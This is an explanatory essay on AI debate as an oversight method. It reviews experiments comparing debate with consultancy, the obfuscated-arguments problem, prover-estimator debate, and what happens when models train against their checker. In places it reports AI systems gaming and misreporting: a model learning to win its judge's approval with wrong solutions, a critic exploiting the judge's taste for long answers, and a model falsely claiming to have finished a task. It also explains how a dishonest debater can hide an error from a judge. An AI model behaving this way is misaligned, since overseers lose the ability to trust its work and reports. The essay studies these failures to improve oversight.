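In a debate, one side usually has to defend a wrong answer, which Bowman's model was never told to do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments on whether people can still judge well under these conditions. In 2022, short debates about the same kind of stories did not improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single debater argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. But only the debaters in that study could see the story. In later studies with AI debaters, the advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves, so some of the benefit probably came from having someone find the relevant passage.

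Consultancy is also easy to beat, because researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that used a harder comparison, *open consultancy*, in which people talk to a strong model that argues for whatever answer it prefers. None of the oversight methods tested did better overall. This result matters for anyone who wants more accurate answers today, but it is weaker evidence about overseeing a model that might be dishonest, because open consultancy works well only if the model usually argues for the truth.

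Debate compares more favourably with ordinary consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging disputed factual claims were right 70.1 per cent of the time with debate, significantly more often than with consultancy. The benefit was largest for people who already held mainstream beliefs and so presumably had the least need of it.

Carro and colleagues studied 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main debate condition, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

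| Method | Right before (per cent) | Right after (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Debate, then discussion among participants | 52.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The gains from debate alone and from the weighted vote were statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people, whose right answers rose from 38 to 53. However, the group started well below 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, and finished only about 1.5 standard errors above it. If everyone had guessed again, that would on average have produced about half of the gain. The debate group finished 9 percentage points above the consultancy group, but that gap is only about 1.2 standard errors. Debate probably helped, though the size of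 the benefit is very uncertain.

The weighted vote did best, but the researchers calculated it from answers that participants in the debate and discussion groups had already given. People in the discussion group were already right 63.0 per cent of the time after reading the debate, and discussing it did not make them more accurate.

AI judges gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, although the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model wrote programs or solved grid puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether the answers were correct. In some runs, another copy of the strong model first gave its opinion of the answer.

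This criticism raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues treat these two conditions as a hypothesis because they come from only five pairs.

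### An error that both sides know about and neither can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob wins because he knows which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that honest debaters often don't know where the error is. They held debates about physics questions with people as both debaters and judges, and improved the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way around them. For example, they required debaters to state explicit claims so that they couldn't evade questions. They had no remedy for the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the error.

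Factoring gives a simple example. Suppose a number with 617 digits is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 statements is false. Bob knows this from the quick test, but anyone who could always name the right range could factor the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Bob can only pick a range at random, as in a random spot check, and will be wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

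Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for defending any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and argues for two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim, F, with two statements: "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". If A is true, the second statement is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first statement is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition isn't met. Exactly one statement is false either way, but if Bob doesn't know whether A is true, he can only give each a 50 per cent chance of being the false one. Alice can split both statements in a similar way, using new statements that Bob can't judge either, to get four statements that each have a 25 per cent chance of being false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements,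 and only one is false.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest Bob could respond to an honest argument by saying that there must be an error somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step that anyone checks is correct, while Bob insists that it contains an error he can't locate. The judge will therefore accept some false claims if it always believes Alice and reject some true ones if it always believes Bob.

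In the factoring example, a judge might become suspicious after learning that finding factors is hard, but the physics arguments contained no such clue. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 steps each when less than half written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step. Barnes and Christiano say they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so the problem may be less common than this suggests.

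They think the difficulty comes from how experts know things. A physicist may be justifiably 90 per cent sure of an answer from long experience with similar problems, but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. The argument written for the judge then has a different structure from the physicist's own reasons, so the physicist's expertise may not help find an error in it. For this reason, claims that depend on concepts people lack, such as those Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero, would be especially hard to debate.

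### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

Debaters can avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the honest side can win with limited computing. But writing out the whole argument gives up the main advantage of debate, which was that nobody had to write or read all of it.

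Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead change Bob's task. Alice, the *prover*, splits the main claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim in the next round, and the debate continues this way. After the last round, a person judges the statement that remains. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses points otherwise. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's.

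Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Bob hasn't conceded anything, because these estimates imply that the main claim is false. Alice then picks a subclaim at random and says that 90 per cent is too low. If a person could judge that subclaim immediately, Alice would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points the other time. The average gain is zero because Alice can't find the false subclaim either.

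If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, Bob is wrong to doubt them. Alice can pick any subclaim, say that Bob's probability for it is too low, and defend the subclaim until a person confirms it. Each round is worth more points than the last, so this final correction outweighs any points Alice lost earlier.

Bob could still damage a good argument by raising a small doubt about many subclaims at once. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires the argument to be *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

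chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims and exactly one of them is wrong, each has a 10 per cent chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 10. Now suppose that eight of 12 studies find that a drug works. Two of the eight would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If two are wrong, each of the eight has a 25 per cent chance of being one of them, so ρ is only 4.

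Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the argument splits. They also prove that the estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low with only somewhat more computing than the prover uses, even if the argument is obfuscated and unstable. The method rejects a true claim if the only available argument for it is too unstable, which is safer than accepting false claims.

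The guarantee is weak for a chain of 1,000 essential steps. If the chain is split in half ten times, each split has a ρ of 2, and an honest prover is guaranteed only about 1/2,000 of a point. To keep a dishonest prover's gains below that, the estimator needs computing that grows, in the proof, with the square of 2,000, or four million. Checking all 1,000 steps would be easier. The method saves work when the conclusion can hold even if some subclaims are mistaken, as in the drug example. It also works only with a few subclaims at a time, because each extra subclaim multiplies the proof's limit on the estimator's computing by about eight. These are worst-case limits, and real debates might do better.

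The theorem assumes that an honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim and that a person judges the last statement correctly. It doesn't show that important questions have stable arguments, or that training would lead real models to the strategies it describes. The earlier version defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found the error and corrected it in the revised version from July 2026.

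### Judgments that don't combine easily

These debates end with something a person can judge correctly, such as whether 15 is prime. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks on which a debate may never reach such a point. It considers a plan in which AI agents research whether the next AI model is safe and people review their work. Some of this research consists of *fuzzy* tasks, which have no clear standard of correctness. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, but on others people's judgment is systematically wrong.

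Someone has to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model reveals about a new model. Splitting the safety question into parts doesn't remove this judgment, because one of the parts still requires it. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole question, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often this is true.

Even correct judgments of the parts can combine into a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies find no sign that a model has a hidden goal, and each study is twice as likely to find nothing if there is no hidden goal as if there is one. Starting from even odds, ten independent studies would put the odds against a hidden goal at 1,024 to 1. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than one study, which would put the odds at only 2 to 1. The estimated chance of a hidden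 goal would then be one in three instead of about one in 1,000, although nobody made a mistake in any of the studies.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods can't combine such correlated judgments properly. Prover–estimator debate partly solves this problem, because Bob can say which subclaims are likely to fail together, but it takes too much computing to be practical for hundreds of studies. Bob would also have to notice the shared assumption.

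Scientists usually find such mistakes when a later prediction fails. Bowkis and colleagues think this method is less useful for AI safety, because people might discover the failure only after releasing a dangerous model. Their case rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. They cite tests in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task 29 per cent of the time. People caught those errors, so the tests don't show how many errors go unnoticed.

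### When a model trains against its checker

In the other cases, people mostly checked finished claims. A drug, for example, doesn't change in response to a test of how it works. But oversight of an AI model also has to provide a signal for training, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever the checker rewards.

Suppose reviewers notice 90 of every 100 errors in a model's work, and developers then train the model to avoid criticism. The training could remove those 90 errors and leave the other ten. The reviewers' detection rate would then fall from 90 per cent to zero, even though they were as careful as before. If the remaining errors also make the work look more impressive, training could make them more common. A checker's past record may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will do after such training.

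Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that a model trained without a critic learned to convince its judge with wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They trained a Google model to solve the problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the share of favourable verdicts became the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the model's accuracy. With no critic, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

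The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, while training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. Staying near the peak matters more than raising it, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

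The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early trials its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long responses. The researchers fixed this by penalising criticisms above a word limit of up to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers add restrictions like this, but they acknowledge that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a real error clearly. They also found that an even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but that letting the solver reply to the critic offset this. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training, even though they added nothing when Elasky and colleagues tested models without training them.

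This is good evidence that debate can slow exploitation of an AI judge on problems with definite answers. It doesn't show that debate would protect a human judge or work on fuzzy tasks, which have no answer key for checking whether rewards have diverged from accuracy.

The two problems also need different amounts of checking. Catacutan's team could spend six months on one claim about enterololin, but training requires far too many verdicts for anyone to check each one that thoroughly. Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human judges' verdicts, which would produce verdicts with less human work but give the debaters a new checker to exploit. Training can tolerate some wrong verdicts if honesty is rewarded on average, which is all that the guarantee for prover–estimator debate covers. Someone deciding whether to act on a single claim needs to know whether that claim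 is true, and can use a test that the model never trained against.
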